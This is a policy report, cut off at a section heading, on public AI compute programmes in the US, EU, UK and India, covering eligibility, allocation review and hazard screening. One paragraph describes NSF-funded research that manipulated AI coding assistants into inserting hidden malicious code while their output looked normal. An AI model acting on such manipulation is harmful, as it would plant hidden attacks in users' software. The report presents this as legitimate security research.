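# Who gets publicly funded AI compute, and whether hazardous research is screened

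## What public AI compute programmes are and how an application moves through them

In a public compute programme, a government pays for AI computing and decides who may use it. The computing usually happens on a supercomputer with many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training or running an AI model. Researchers, and in many countries small companies, apply for time on the machine much as they would for a research grant, but successful applicants receive computing hours instead of money.

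The usual argument for public funding is that people who could do useful work with such machines lack access to them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, made that case in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). NSF adds elsewhere that public machines can support early, risky work long before it has commercial value. Europeans worry more about dependence. In *The European Union's AI Factories*, Lemke and Schneider (2025) counted about 24,000 AI chips in Jupiter, the EU's most powerful public machine, compared with 200,000 in a single cluster belonging to the American company xAI.

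These are all reasons to let more people in quickly. ACCESS, the NSF-funded programme that shares out time on American academic supercomputers, lists the reduction of "real and perceived barriers" among its goals. Any new check on applicants could become such a barrier, so it has to be justified against the programme's purpose. NSF's goals for AI computing also include better interpretability, security and trust, so some of the research it wants to attract examines how AI systems fail and how to attack them. In an application, that research can look a lot like the work a screener would want to stop.

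### GPU-hours, allocations and host sites

Most programmes ration time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so 100 chips running for 100 hours use 10,000 GPU-hours. When the cloud company Voltage Park joined the American effort, NSF announced that the company would contribute one million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, enough to run about 114 chips for a year. Isambard-AI, a British public machine with 5,448 chips, could deliver the same number of hours in under eight days.

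Two projects with the same number of GPU-hours can do very different amounts of computing, because chips differ. The Indian government's price list from its suppliers' bids shows how much hourly prices vary by chip. In the Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), the lowest on-demand bid is about 45 rupees for an hour on NVIDIA's small L4 chip and 323 rupees for an hour on its B200.

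The US Department of Energy instead measures computing time in node-hours. A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reported an award of 470,000 node-hours on its Frontier machine to Brant Robertson of the University of California, Santa Cruz, for work on the gas between galaxies. Each Frontier node has four AI chips, so the award equals nearly 1.9 million GPU-hours.

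An allocation is an award of a fixed amount of machine time to one project for a fixed period, often a year. The principal investigator leads the project and is responsible for its users. The host site is the university or computing centre that runs the machine and issues accounts on it; the term in American documents is "resource provider". The host site and the body that makes the award are often different organisations, so each could assume that the other has checked something.

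### The American programmes

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) goes back to a 2020 law in which Congress told NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force to study the idea. The task force worked from 2021 to 2023 and proposed building the resource in phases. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and a group of companies and non-profits, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI, which contributed computing time, credits and access to models.

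The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). To replace it, NSF invited bids in September 2025 to run a NAIRR Operations Center, although FedScoop noted that Congress had not authorised a full-scale version of the resource. A year later, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. NSF describes the centre's job as turning the successful parts of the pilot into "a sustained national capability".

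NAIRR became a standing operation in September 2026, in the sense that it now has a funded organisation to run it, but the handover from the pilot will take longer. NSF's call for bids gave the winner 12 months to replace the pilot's web portal and submit a plan for handling allocations, and 24 months to finish taking over the pilot's operations. Counting from the announcement, the handover period runs to about September 2028, so a researcher who applies in late 2026 probably still goes through the pilot's procedures. The centre does not use its funding to buy supercomputers, but it is responsible for establishing "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources". That makes the next two years a natural time to add a screening step, or to decide against one.

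NAIRR has supported over 800 research projects since 2024. Its hardware is harder to quantify because NAIRR borrows most of it. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists five federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100-generation chips, along with many older ones, and notes that three large commercial clouds had paused their offers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated early on that the pilot's total computing power was equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s.

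ACCESS takes projects from any field, not only AI. NCSA's *ACCESS* describes it as a five-year, $52 million project. According to ACCESS's *Impact* figures for June 2026, 58,952 people had held or shared an allocation since it launched in September 2022. Some machines take projects from both ACCESS and NAIRR. In one call for new machines, NSF expected at least 90% of the capacity to be allocated through a national peer-reviewed process such as ACCESS or NAIRR. Adding a hazard check to the procedures of these two programmes could therefore cover much of NSF-funded academic computing.

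The Department of Energy runs larger machines and gives larger awards. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility describes the department's INCITE programme as open to research that needs extreme-scale computing. In 2027, INCITE will award up to 60% of the allocatable time on Frontier and on Argonne's Aurora. It expects typical awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours.

The department's newer Genesis Mission funds AI-driven science. It chose nearly 300 projects in July 2026, in fields that include national security, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). It chose another 18 in October, bringing the first-year total to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). These totals count projects, not machine time, so Genesis's scale can't be compared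 directly with that of the other programmes.

### Europe and Asia

The main actor in the EU is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a legal and funding body through which the Union and participating countries invest in supercomputers. Its AI Factories combine a supercomputer with training and support for users. Lemke and Schneider counted 19 AI Factories by October 2025, most of which grew out of existing scientific machines. Researchers, start-ups and smaller firms use the AI Factories for free.

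AI Gigafactories are the planned next size up. EuroHPC has had the legal power to support them since 20 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). It opened the competition in July. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each one to have computing power equal to at least 75,000 H100s, about three times Jupiter's.

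The Gigafactories will also be run differently. A consortium will build and operate each one, and EuroHPC and the participating countries will buy a guaranteed share of its time. Bidders go through a detailed check of who owns and controls them, because EuroHPC wants the facilities beyond the reach of foreign law. The check does not cover the facilities' eventual users. Because a consortium will run each machine, the public buyers will have to settle by contract how much say they keep over who uses it.

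Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a partnership of the government, its research funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), two universities and several chip and computer makers. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists two machines, Isambard-AI at Bristol and Zenith at Cambridge. OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry from April, lists Dawn, an earlier Cambridge machine, instead of Zenith. The government has committed £1 billion to expand AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. The largest of the three application routes currently allows up to 150,000 GPU-hours, a little more than Isambard-AI provides in one day at full capacity.

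India relies on private clouds instead. The IndiaAI Mission, under the Ministry of Electronics and IT, invited companies to bid prices for each type of chip, and by May 2025 its suppliers offered 34,333 GPUs. That figure includes both powerful and modest chips, and after 18 months it is almost certainly out of date. The mission also picks companies to build Indian foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt. One of these companies, Soket AI, plans an open-source model for sectors including defence.

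Other Asian governments have their own schemes. Japan's research institute AIST runs a supercomputer called ABCI for AI work. South Korea has a national supercomputing centre at the institute KISTI, and Singapore and Taiwan each have one too. In China, several cities give companies vouchers for computing time. One cannot infer from India's arrangements how any of these schemes vet their users.

| Programme | Who runs or pays for it | Scale | What an applicant gets | Source |
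|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | NSF, with an operations centre in San Diego | Over 800 projects since 2024 (September 2026) | Machine time, cloud credits, model access | NSF |
| ACCESS (US) | NSF | 58,952 users with an allocation; 55 resources (June 2026) | Credits to exchange for machine time | ACCESS |
| INCITE (US) | Department of Energy | Up to 60% of allocatable time on Frontier and Aurora (for 2027) | Very large blocks of machine time | INCITE |
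| Genesis Mission (US) | Department of Energy | 297 projects (October 2026) | Research project awards | Department of Energy |
| AI Factories (EU) | EuroHPC and partner countries | 19 selected; about 24,000 chips in the strongest (October 2025) | Free machine time for researchers, start-ups and smaller firms | Lemke and Schneider |
| AI Gigafactories (EU) | Consortia, with EuroHPC and participating countries as buyers | Planned; at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each (July 2026) | Access to the publicly bought share of time | EuroHPC Joint Undertaking |
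| AIRR (UK) | UK government and UKRI | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, plus a Cambridge machine (April 2026) | Machine time by one of three routes | OECD |
| IndiaAI (India) | Ministry of Electronics and IT | 34,333 GPUs on offer (May 2025) | Time on private clouds at tendered prices | Press Information Bureau |

### From proposal to login

Dahan, who works on the NAIRR pilot's coordination team, described the pilot's process in January 2026. NSF first sets the eligibility rules and the research areas it wants to favour. A researcher then submits a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers read in rounds held about once a month. A matching committee, with a representative from every organisation that offers a machine, then decides where each project will run and may change the amount of compute. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to be hidden from the companies.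 The host site then spends one to three weeks setting the project up, and the principal investigator submits progress reports.

ACCESS spreads the decisions more widely. Its staff manage the process, a committee of volunteer experts reviews the larger requests, and the host site can approve, modify or decline a request to use its machine. But if the applicant already holds a grant that passed merit review, in which experts judge a proposal's scientific value, ACCESS does not review the intellectual case again. A different funder may therefore have already made the main judgement of the project's purpose, perhaps without considering that it would use a supercomputer.

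The applicant's home institution, the university or company that employs them, doesn't vote on the application, but ACCESS relies on an institutional affiliation and a matching email address to establish a person's identity. The principal investigator can add colleagues after the project starts and is responsible for making sure they qualify, so reviewers may never have seen the names of some users.

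Elsewhere, different people do the same jobs. In Britain, applicants use a central portal, and the universities of Bristol and Cambridge host the machines. In India, experts chose the first four model-building companies from 506 proposals over several rounds, and commercial cloud firms supply the chips. The AI Factories aim to give even their largest applicants access within 10 working days, which leaves little time to consult an outside specialist.

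### Entitlement, trust and danger

Several people look at an application during this process, but none of them has necessarily asked whether the work is safe. Entitlement, trust and danger are separate questions. Entitlement depends on whether the applicant belongs to the group the programme serves. Trust depends on whether applicants are who they claim to be, who controls their employer, and whether sanctions or similar restrictions apply. Danger depends on the work itself and what its results could do in anyone's hands.

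Whether an applicant is entitled to compute, whether they can be trusted and whether their project is dangerous are separate questions, and the answers often differ. Under ACCESS rules, a retired professor with no current affiliation is not entitled to an allocation, however harmless the project. A student from a foreign university on one of the US government's restricted lists fails on trust, even if the plan is to teach a model to recognise crop pests. A respected virologist at an American university who wants to train a model to predict which mutations help a virus spread is entitled to an allocation, and there is no reason for distrust. But the virologist's credentials can't settle whether the model would be dangerous.

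NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette who built a tool called MalInstructCoder. They used it to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal, and they uncovered a new security risk. This is dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results could also help someone cause serious harm. Supporting it looks like the right decision, because companies can hardly defend against an attack they don't know about, but someone has to make that judgement.

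The published review criteria for ACCESS and NAIRR do not include whether the research is hazardous. ACCESS reviewers consider the methods, the research plan, the efficient use of the machine and the fit with any supporting grant. NAIRR reviewers consider fit with the focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need, the team's experience and the resource estimate. A reviewer may still raise a hazard, and a host site may run checks it does not advertise, so the lack of a published criterion does not prove that nobody screens for hazardous research.

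The programmes have put their effort into checking whether users are entitled to access and can be trusted. After an NSF notice on research security in July 2025, ACCESS excluded unaffiliated researchers, required users' email addresses to match their employers and barred users associated with listed foreign entities. None of these changes would affect the virologist's application.

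## Deciding who may apply

An allocation office can usually decide whether an applicant is eligible before anyone reviews the proposed research. It looks at the type of organisation the applicant works for and where that organisation is established. It may also consider the applicant's nationality or residence, or whether the organisation is foreign-owned, and it may charge companies for computing time. Most programmes have strict rules about the organisation's type and location, but much less about nationality and ownership. Most also provide computing time for free, although companies often have to accept other conditions.

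### The United States

To lead a project under ACCESS, a researcher or educator must be based in the US and be at least a graduate student. The general rule does not mention citizenship. Graduate students can lead only the smaller types of project, with an adviser's guidance. Undergraduates can join a project but not lead one. Universities, museums, libraries, military academies and companies qualify. Federally funded research centres qualify if their agency doesn't normally give staff a suitable machine.

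ACCESS does not support proprietary or confidential work, so a company has to be ready to publish the work it does there. ACCESS tells company researchers to contact its help desk before preparing a request, and says small firms with a government research grant or a university partner are especially likely to succeed.

NAIRR's eligibility rules are narrower. Michael and Middelkoop (2025) explained in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* that the principal investigator and all other users must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the US. Users don't need US citizenship unless a particular machine requires it, as some at federal facilities do. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists academic institutions, non-profits, and federal, state, local and tribal agencies among the eligible organisations. Microsoft, a contributor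 to the pilot, says that start-ups and small businesses need a federal grant to qualify.

The two programmes differ most on foreign collaborators. Under ACCESS, a professor in Ohio can add a colleague at the University of Toronto to a project if the colleague is not on any of several US government lists and the host site has no stricter rule. Under NAIRR, the colleague would also need a position at an eligible American organisation. Since the two programmes share some machines, whether the colleague can use one of them can depend on which programme the professor applied to.

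Under ACCESS rules, a researcher abroad needs an eligible US-based principal investigator, who must have a substantive role and can't simply act as a proxy. If part of the project takes place abroad or has foreign funding, US researchers must make a real intellectual contribution to it.

In past years, the Department of Energy's INCITE programme was more open than either. It accepted proposals from researchers based outside the US, and from industry as well as universities, although the department can change those terms with each annual call.

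### The European Union

EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking behind the AI Factories, runs separate calls for industry and science. Only companies can apply to the call for industrial innovation. The call for science and collaborative EU projects is open to universities, research institutes, public authorities and companies, if they are established in an EU member state or a country associated with Horizon 2020, an earlier EU research programme. Machine time is free under both calls.

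The term "associated" is broad. For the EU's share of time on machines acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including Israel, Tunisia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Eligibility depends on where an applicant is established or located, not on nationality, so an American working at a Finnish university would qualify.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets separate rules for the planned AI Gigafactories. Under Article 12b(15) of the amended law, EuroHPC's governing board must open the EU's share of time on each machine to users who reside, are established or are located in a member state or in a country associated with one of three EU funding programmes. Access is free for bodies governed by public law and for the private innovation activities of scale-ups and small and medium-sized firms. Other industrial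 users get free access for work connected to research funded by those EU programmes, or if they hold a Seal of Excellence, a quality label the EU gives to strong proposals.

A large carmaker that wants to train a model with its own money does not qualify for free access. The regulation doesn't set a price for such a company and lets the governing board decide the conditions of access.

The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a Gigafactory's computing equipment. The participating countries must at least match that, and the EU and each country get machine time in proportion to what they paid. In a Gigafactory of the minimum size, equal to 75,000 H100 chips, 17% is 12,750 chips, which could deliver about 112 million GPU-hours a year if they ran nonstop. If the participating countries only match the EU's money, the consortium that runs the Gigafactory keeps the other 66% of the machine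 time for its own customers, and Article 12b(15) does not cover that time.

Article 12b(18) does cover those customers. Each Gigafactory will have a public governance body of representatives from the European Commission and the countries that helped pay for the facility. The consortium needs this body's explicit approval before it makes an access agreement with an entity from outside the EU if the agreement might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The consortium also needs approval for a change in ultimate ownership or a significant change in the facility's strategic purpose.

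It is not clear who decides whether an agreement "might raise concerns". The regulation leaves the body's working arrangements to the contract for each Gigafactory. If a contract lets the consortium make the initial judgement, the consortium will decide whether to refer its own paying customers for review. That seems unwise, and the EU could avoid it by having the consortium notify the body of every agreement with a non-EU customer.

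How foreign ownership affects eligibility is also unsettled. An Irish subsidiary of an American company appears to meet the test in Article 12b(15) because it is established in a member state. But the regulation also provides for agreements with non-EU countries on user access, and it defines the companies those agreements cover by who controls them, directly or indirectly. Under that definition, the subsidiary might count as American. The contracts will have to specify which approach applies.

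Of these eligibility rules, Article 12b(18) comes closest to case-by-case review, because officials look at a specific agreement before the customer gets access. However, the rule is meant to protect the EU's strategic position, so the public body would never review a French company with a dangerous project.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AIRR has several application routes with different entry rules. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route, which gives researchers from universities, companies and other organisations up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. The project leader's contract with their organisation must outlast the project. In a companion notice on the Rapid Access route, UKRI offers 20,000 GPU-hours to small and medium-sized firms with a UK company registration number.

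The larger Innovator route, which had a limit of 150,000 GPU-hours, stopped taking applications in January 2026. Under UKRI's guidance, it was open to UK-registered businesses of any size, charities, non-profits, and research organisations including universities and National Health Service bodies. The UK government's later *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, let applicants request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI.

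The UK government's venture fund, Sovereign AI, invests in start-ups and can give them up to 1 million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The government's *Cloud access call* offered small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each in credits for commercial clouds. It aimed to pick about 20 projects and accepted applications for only one week in July.

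The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires all projects to take place in the UK and aim to deliver benefits there. AIRR's published eligibility criteria include no nationality test or limit on foreign ownership. A foreign company's British subsidiary can have a UK company number, although separate security checks may still exclude it.

Companies don't pay for AIRR time, but they must put their own money into the project. Free computing counts as a subsidy under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, so UKRI caps the computing's share of a project's total eligible cost. The cap is lower for bigger firms and for work closer to market.

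| Size of firm | Feasibility study or industrial research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | 45% |
| Medium | 60% | 35% |
| Large | 50% | 25% |

Suppose two companies each win 10,000 GPU-hours through the Gateway route. At an assumed price of £2 an hour, each award is worth £20,000. If the first is a small firm doing a feasibility study, the award can cover up to 70% of the project's cost, so the project must cost at least £28,571 and the firm must pay at least £8,571 of that. If the second is a large firm doing experimental development, the limit is 25%, so the project must cost at least £80,000 and the firm must pay at least £60,000.

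The large firm therefore has to contribute seven times as much to receive the same amount of computing. If it had only £30,000 of eligible costs of its own, the limit would cut its award to £10,000, or 5,000 GPU-hours. Universities don't have to meet these ratios or state their costs.

### Companies and the ban on commercial use

The Rapid Access route is meant to help firms develop AI products before launch. But every Isambard-AI user must accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, which prohibit "any commercial use". The terms require users to make their results freely available and to promise that their research is not for "private or commercial consumption or gain". If the terms are read literally, a start-up awarded computing time by UKRI could breach its contract with Bristol by using that time.

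Companies use the machine. The University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* directs applicants to Rapid Access and the other routes that admit businesses. Simon McIntosh-Smith, the Bristol professor who leads the Isambard project, said on the podcast Node to Node that many users now work at companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms.

The ban on commercial use comes from the grant that paid for Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* reproduces the grant's principles for access, which include "No commercial use". The intended users were universities, non-profit research organisations, other academics and public bodies, with no mention of companies. The grant began in October 2023, according to the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, and by 2025 AIRR had routes for businesses. The government seems to have widened the programme without fully rewriting the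 older terms.

The rules mostly fit together if "commercial use" refers to what someone does with the machine, not who employs them. Schedule 4 counts experimental development, including work towards new products, as research. Schedule 1 leaves intellectual property with whoever creates it, unless the parties agree otherwise. On this reading, a start-up can train and test a prototype on Isambard-AI, but it can't run the finished product there for paying customers. That matches Rapid Access, which covers work before market launch.

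A start-up developing a product presumably hopes to profit from it, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to do research for commercial gain. It is also unclear how a company can make all its results freely available and still own something valuable. Publishing the findings while keeping the trained model might be enough, but the terms don't specify this. UKRI's offer letter to each successful applicant contains further conditions, which may settle this. A firm whose main asset will be the model should probably get the answer in writing before it starts training.

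### India

India puts more weight on an applicant's track record. IndiaAI accepts researchers who have an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), a total of 150 citations, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent AI journal. The criteria for students include an IndiaAI fellowship, AI projects and a relevant academic background.

Start-ups need government recognition, which is available to firms incorporated in India that are no more than 10 years old and have annual turnover of up to 1 billion rupees. IndiaAI also looks for experience in AI and either 5 million rupees of annual revenue or 10 million rupees of funding. Other criteria, which appear to be meant for public bodies, are AI experience and a letter from a senior official, such as a civil servant of at least joint secretary rank or the director of the organisation.

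In India, users pay for most of their computing. *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a written answer to parliament in March from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, reports that the lowest bids averaged 115 rupees per GPU-hour and that the government would cover up to 40% of an eligible user's cost. At that average, 10,000 GPU-hours cost 1.15 million rupees, of which the government pays 460,000 with the full subsidy and the user pays 690,000. A British firm with a Gateway award would pay nothing for the same number of hours, but it would have to show its own spending on the rest of the project.

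The table below compares the programmes' general eligibility rules. A dash means these rules don't include a given test, although a host site or a later security check may add one.

| Programme | Organisations | Place | Nationality or residence | Foreign ownership | What companies give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | Universities, non-profits, companies | Leader based in the US; colleagues may be abroad | Restrictions linked to state sponsors of terrorism | Restricted-entity lists | Open publication |
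| NAIRR | Universities, non-profits, public agencies, some small firms | All users work through a US-based organisation | Citizenship for some machines | — | Open results |
| AI Factories | Companies, universities, public bodies | EU or associated country for the science call | — | — | A report and publicity |
| AI Gigafactories (EU share) | Public and private users | EU or associated country | Residence is one way to qualify | Unclear for EU subsidiaries | Nothing for smaller firms; no price set for others |
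| AIRR | Universities, public bodies, charities, companies | Work done in the UK | — | — | The rest of the project's cost |
| IndiaAI | Researchers, students, start-ups, public bodies | Start-ups incorporated in India | — | — | At least 60% of the computing cost |

### Who is left out

People without an employer have the hardest time qualifying. ACCESS doesn't give unaffiliated researchers their own allocations or let them use its machines as part of someone else's project. The Gateway route requires the project leader to have a contract with an eligible organisation, although UKRI describes the route as open to "individual research". An independent researcher might meet this requirement by registering a company, provided the company can employ its founder for longer than the project lasts.

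Junior researchers can also be shut out of the largest awards. Academic applicants to Britain's open access call had to be lecturers or the equivalent, and assessors considered whether they had used GPUs before. A postdoctoral researcher who wanted a million GPU-hours needed a more senior colleague to lead the application. In India, a new researcher without enough citations or a journal paper has to qualify another way.

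For small companies, the obstacle in NAIRR is often that they have no federal grant. UIDP, which promotes partnerships between universities and industry, advises firms that can't apply for computing credits to work with an eligible academic or non-profit partner. This may work for a company with good university contacts, but the partner will have a say in the project and NAIRR will expect open results.

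The best evidence on universities comes from Britain. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a government-commissioned evaluation of AIRR's early period found 414 projects at 43 universities, an average of almost ten each. Britain has well over 100 universities, so most had none.

These figures don't include how many universities applied and failed. But the evaluation found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand in this period, so a shortage of machine time is unlikely to be the main explanation. Some universities may have had no researchers who needed a supercomputer. Others may have lacked staff to prepare the code and the application, in which case looser eligibility rules wouldn't have helped much.

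The vast majority of users in the evaluation's survey said that AIRR's benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, but the survey would not have included people who were ineligible or who gave up on the application. The potential user base seems to be changing too. Salmon also described a study of five years of publications by the consultancy Technopolis, which found that references to AI had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. Few researchers in those fields have a supercomputing specialist nearby.

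Several programmes have tried to help newcomers. When Gateway applications of similar quality compete for limited time, UKRI uses partial randomisation and gives priority to people who haven't used AIRR before. The NAIRR pilot added small start-up awards. Applicants fill in an online form, can attach a one-page document, and get a decision within two weeks. ACCESS accepts researchers who have no grant, although they can hold only one allocation. It also gives university support staff computing time so they can help local researchers try the machines.

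Microsoft encourages NAIRR applications from rural areas, from institutions that serve minority students, and from states that are in a federal programme because they have historically received little research funding. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of regional AI hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists will work together to widen access. The Gigafactory regulation requires EuroHPC's board to monitor how the EU's time is divided among types of user and to correct any significant imbalance.

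These measures mostly help people who already belong to an eligible organisation. They do little for the self-employed researcher, whom ACCESS still excludes.

### What eligibility can do for safety

Requiring an affiliation has some safety value because it gives the programme an organisation to contact, which can discipline the user if something goes wrong. Bristol's terms go further. The contract is with the user's institution, which is liable for what happens under its accounts. The institution can create accounts only for employees of organisations named on the UKRI award. Someone who wants to misuse Isambard-AI would therefore need a job at one of those organisations, a stolen account, or access through a careless colleague.

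Eligibility rules can't separate a safe project from a dangerous one at the same organisation. Suppose a university security lab submits two proposals for 10,000 GPU-hours each. One would train a model to find flaws in hospital software and draft repairs. The other would train a model to turn those flaws into working attacks, and would publish the model. The employer, country, team nationalities and university ownership are the same for both, and neither would pay for its compute, so any eligibility rule that excludes the second proposal also excludes the first.

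Some rules take account of what a project is for. AIRR excludes commercial use, ACCESS excludes secret work, and the Gigafactories' public body can consider the strategic effect of an agreement. None of these criteria is a good proxy for danger. A publicly funded team that shares everything could release a harmful model, and a company with a confidential product might be working on crop yields. Because ACCESS is open to every field, its eligibility check isn't designed to identify sensitive subjects.

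Turning applicants away may not stop their work, because those with money can use other computers. Technopolis estimated that national programmes meet only about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing, and that local or private clusters and commercial clouds meet much of the rest. Stricter eligibility rules would mainly affect people who depend on free computing time, most of whom have no harmful purpose. A self-employed researcher who wants to test how easily an AI model can be tricked is already ineligible for ACCESS, even if the results would be useful.

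## Reviewing applications and dividing the machine time

Once an applicant passes the eligibility check, an allocation office decides whether the project gets machine time, and how much. Some offices ask experts to judge the science. Others just check that the work will run, or serve people in the order they apply, or approve small requests automatically. Britain also draws lots among good proposals. Most programmes combine several of these methods and spend more effort on larger requests.

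That makes sense, because a bad decision wastes more when the award is bigger. At India's average bid price, a wasted award of 5,000 GPU-hours would cost the government about 230,000 rupees in subsidy. An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours, the most anyone could request in Britain's open access call, would take up all of Isambard-AI for almost 11 days.

### Expert review

Experts can compare the likely value of competing projects, which no automatic rule can do. But experts are slow, and there are never enough of them.

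NAIRR asks relatively little of its reviewers. Proposals can be three pages at most, and Michael and Middelkoop suggest spending about one page on the scientific goal and another on the computing estimate. Large or complex requests can get more than the usual two reviewers.

Much of the review involves checking arithmetic. Michael and Middelkoop describe the reviewer as "effectively grading a math problem" and give an example of a request that fails. The applicants ask for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. They cite earlier experiments that took about 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours but never explain how those figures lead to the total.

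In a better example, the applicants know from earlier work that one training run of their model takes about 500 GPU-hours. They plan 200 runs, half on each of two machines, and ask for 50,000 GPU-hours on the first machine and 25,000 hours on the second, which uses a different type of chip. A reviewer can quickly check the first figure, since 100 runs of 500 hours make 50,000.

NAIRR relies partly on other funders to judge scientific merit. A NAIRR call reproduced on Granted AI, a website that lists grants, asks applicants about related funding. Proposals without merit-reviewed support are welcome, but they get an additional review of their scientific merit.

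EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) goes further by letting EU-funded research projects that apply to its AI for Science call pass without another evaluation and giving them priority. This saves experts from judging the same science twice, but the plan may have changed since the grant. A team that won funding to predict how proteins fold might now want to train a model that designs new ones, and no reviewer on the fast track is responsible for catching that change.

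Other applicants to that call go through a technical review and an expert review. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) lists three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Awards then follow the order in which proposals arrived.

Under the rules that EuroHPC JU (2024) published for an earlier AI call, two independent experts scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on the same three criteria. A proposal needed at least 3 on each and at least 10 in total to pass. Among the proposals that passed, the earliest got the machine time. If one award was left, a proposal that arrived on Monday and scored 10 would get it ahead of one that arrived on Tuesday and scored the maximum of 15.

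EuroHPC JU gave every winner on a given machine the same fixed amount of computing time. On MeluXina in Luxembourg, that amount was 25,000 node-hours, the full amount on offer, so there was room for only one project. The Czech and Slovenian machines also had room for one project each, and the six machines together had room for 27.

Reviews of conventional supercomputing projects take much longer. According to *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech national supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, the wait after the deadline is four months for EuroHPC's Regular Access and six months for Extreme Scale Access. A six-month wait may be tolerable for a long-running climate simulation, but it could make a proposal to study the newest AI models out of date before the work starts.

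The largest American awards come from INCITE, whose typical range on Frontier works out at 2 million to 8 million GPU-hours. Applicants who want more are asked to be very explicit about why. One award at the top of the range would equal all the GPU-hours available in Britain's open access call.

### Quick decisions on smaller requests

Several programmes have dropped competitive review for smaller requests. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes a route for small firms, start-ups and new users in which staff process applications in order of arrival. They check eligibility and technical feasibility within two working days, and anyone who passes gets access for one to three months.

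The next route up, EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 23 chips non-stop for three months, with approval within four working days. Requests above 50,000 GPU-hours go to the Large Scale route, where a panel of experts chooses among them, according to *Access calls for AI Factories* from LUMI, the EuroHPC machine in Finland.

In Britain's open access call, 50,000 GPU-hours was the smallest request allowed, and applications went through peer review and a possible lottery. EuroHPC JU takes start-ups' requests in order of arrival, because it has decided that start-ups need a fast answer more than the public needs a comparison of their projects. That seems reasonable while the machines have spare time. When they don't, order of arrival favours firms that already have their code ready and know about the scheme.

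AIRR's own quick routes are smaller. On the Rapid Access route, one member of the delivery team reviews each request for 20,000 GPU-hours. UKRI asks whether the project is in scope, whether AIRR would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about the compliance information. It aims to review requests weekly and to give successful firms access within two weeks of applying.

The Gateway route, for up to 10,000 GPU-hours, used to apply the same three tests. Under the rules UKRI (2025) published in November 2025, staff reviewed applications monthly and applicants could wait two months. The process is now faster but more selective. UKRI aims to make awards every two weeks, with access about a month after submission. Its criteria are novelty in the use of AI, the expected outputs and their benefits, and support for government policy. The published criteria no longer include compliance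 concerns, although applicants still have to supply that information.

Both routes allow a one-off top-up of 50% for projects that have used over 90% of their hours. A Rapid Access project can therefore grow from 20,000 to 30,000 GPU-hours. UKRI reassesses the subsidy before it grants the extra time, but doesn't mention a new review of the work.

India has gone furthest in automating approval. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours once officials have verified the user's registration. Users still have to submit a project proposal with a technical approach, an expected impact and a list of the services they need, but for requests below the threshold, a human might not read the proposal before the work begins.

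A committee reviews larger requests monthly. Applicants submit between the 1st and the 25th, and the committee publishes its approvals on the 10th of the next month. The wait for someone applying in March therefore ranges from 40 days, if they apply on the 1st, to 16 days, if they apply on the 25th.

Automatic approval takes little staff time, is predictable and leaves no room for favouritism. In India, users also have a reason to limit their requests, because they pay most of the cost themselves. But they could get around the threshold by splitting a large request into smaller ones. A user who wants 14,700 GPU-hours could file three requests for 4,900, and IndiaAI mentions no limit on repeat requests in its published answers to users. Counting each user's total over several months would close that gap with almost no burden on honest applicants.

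### Applicants who review each other

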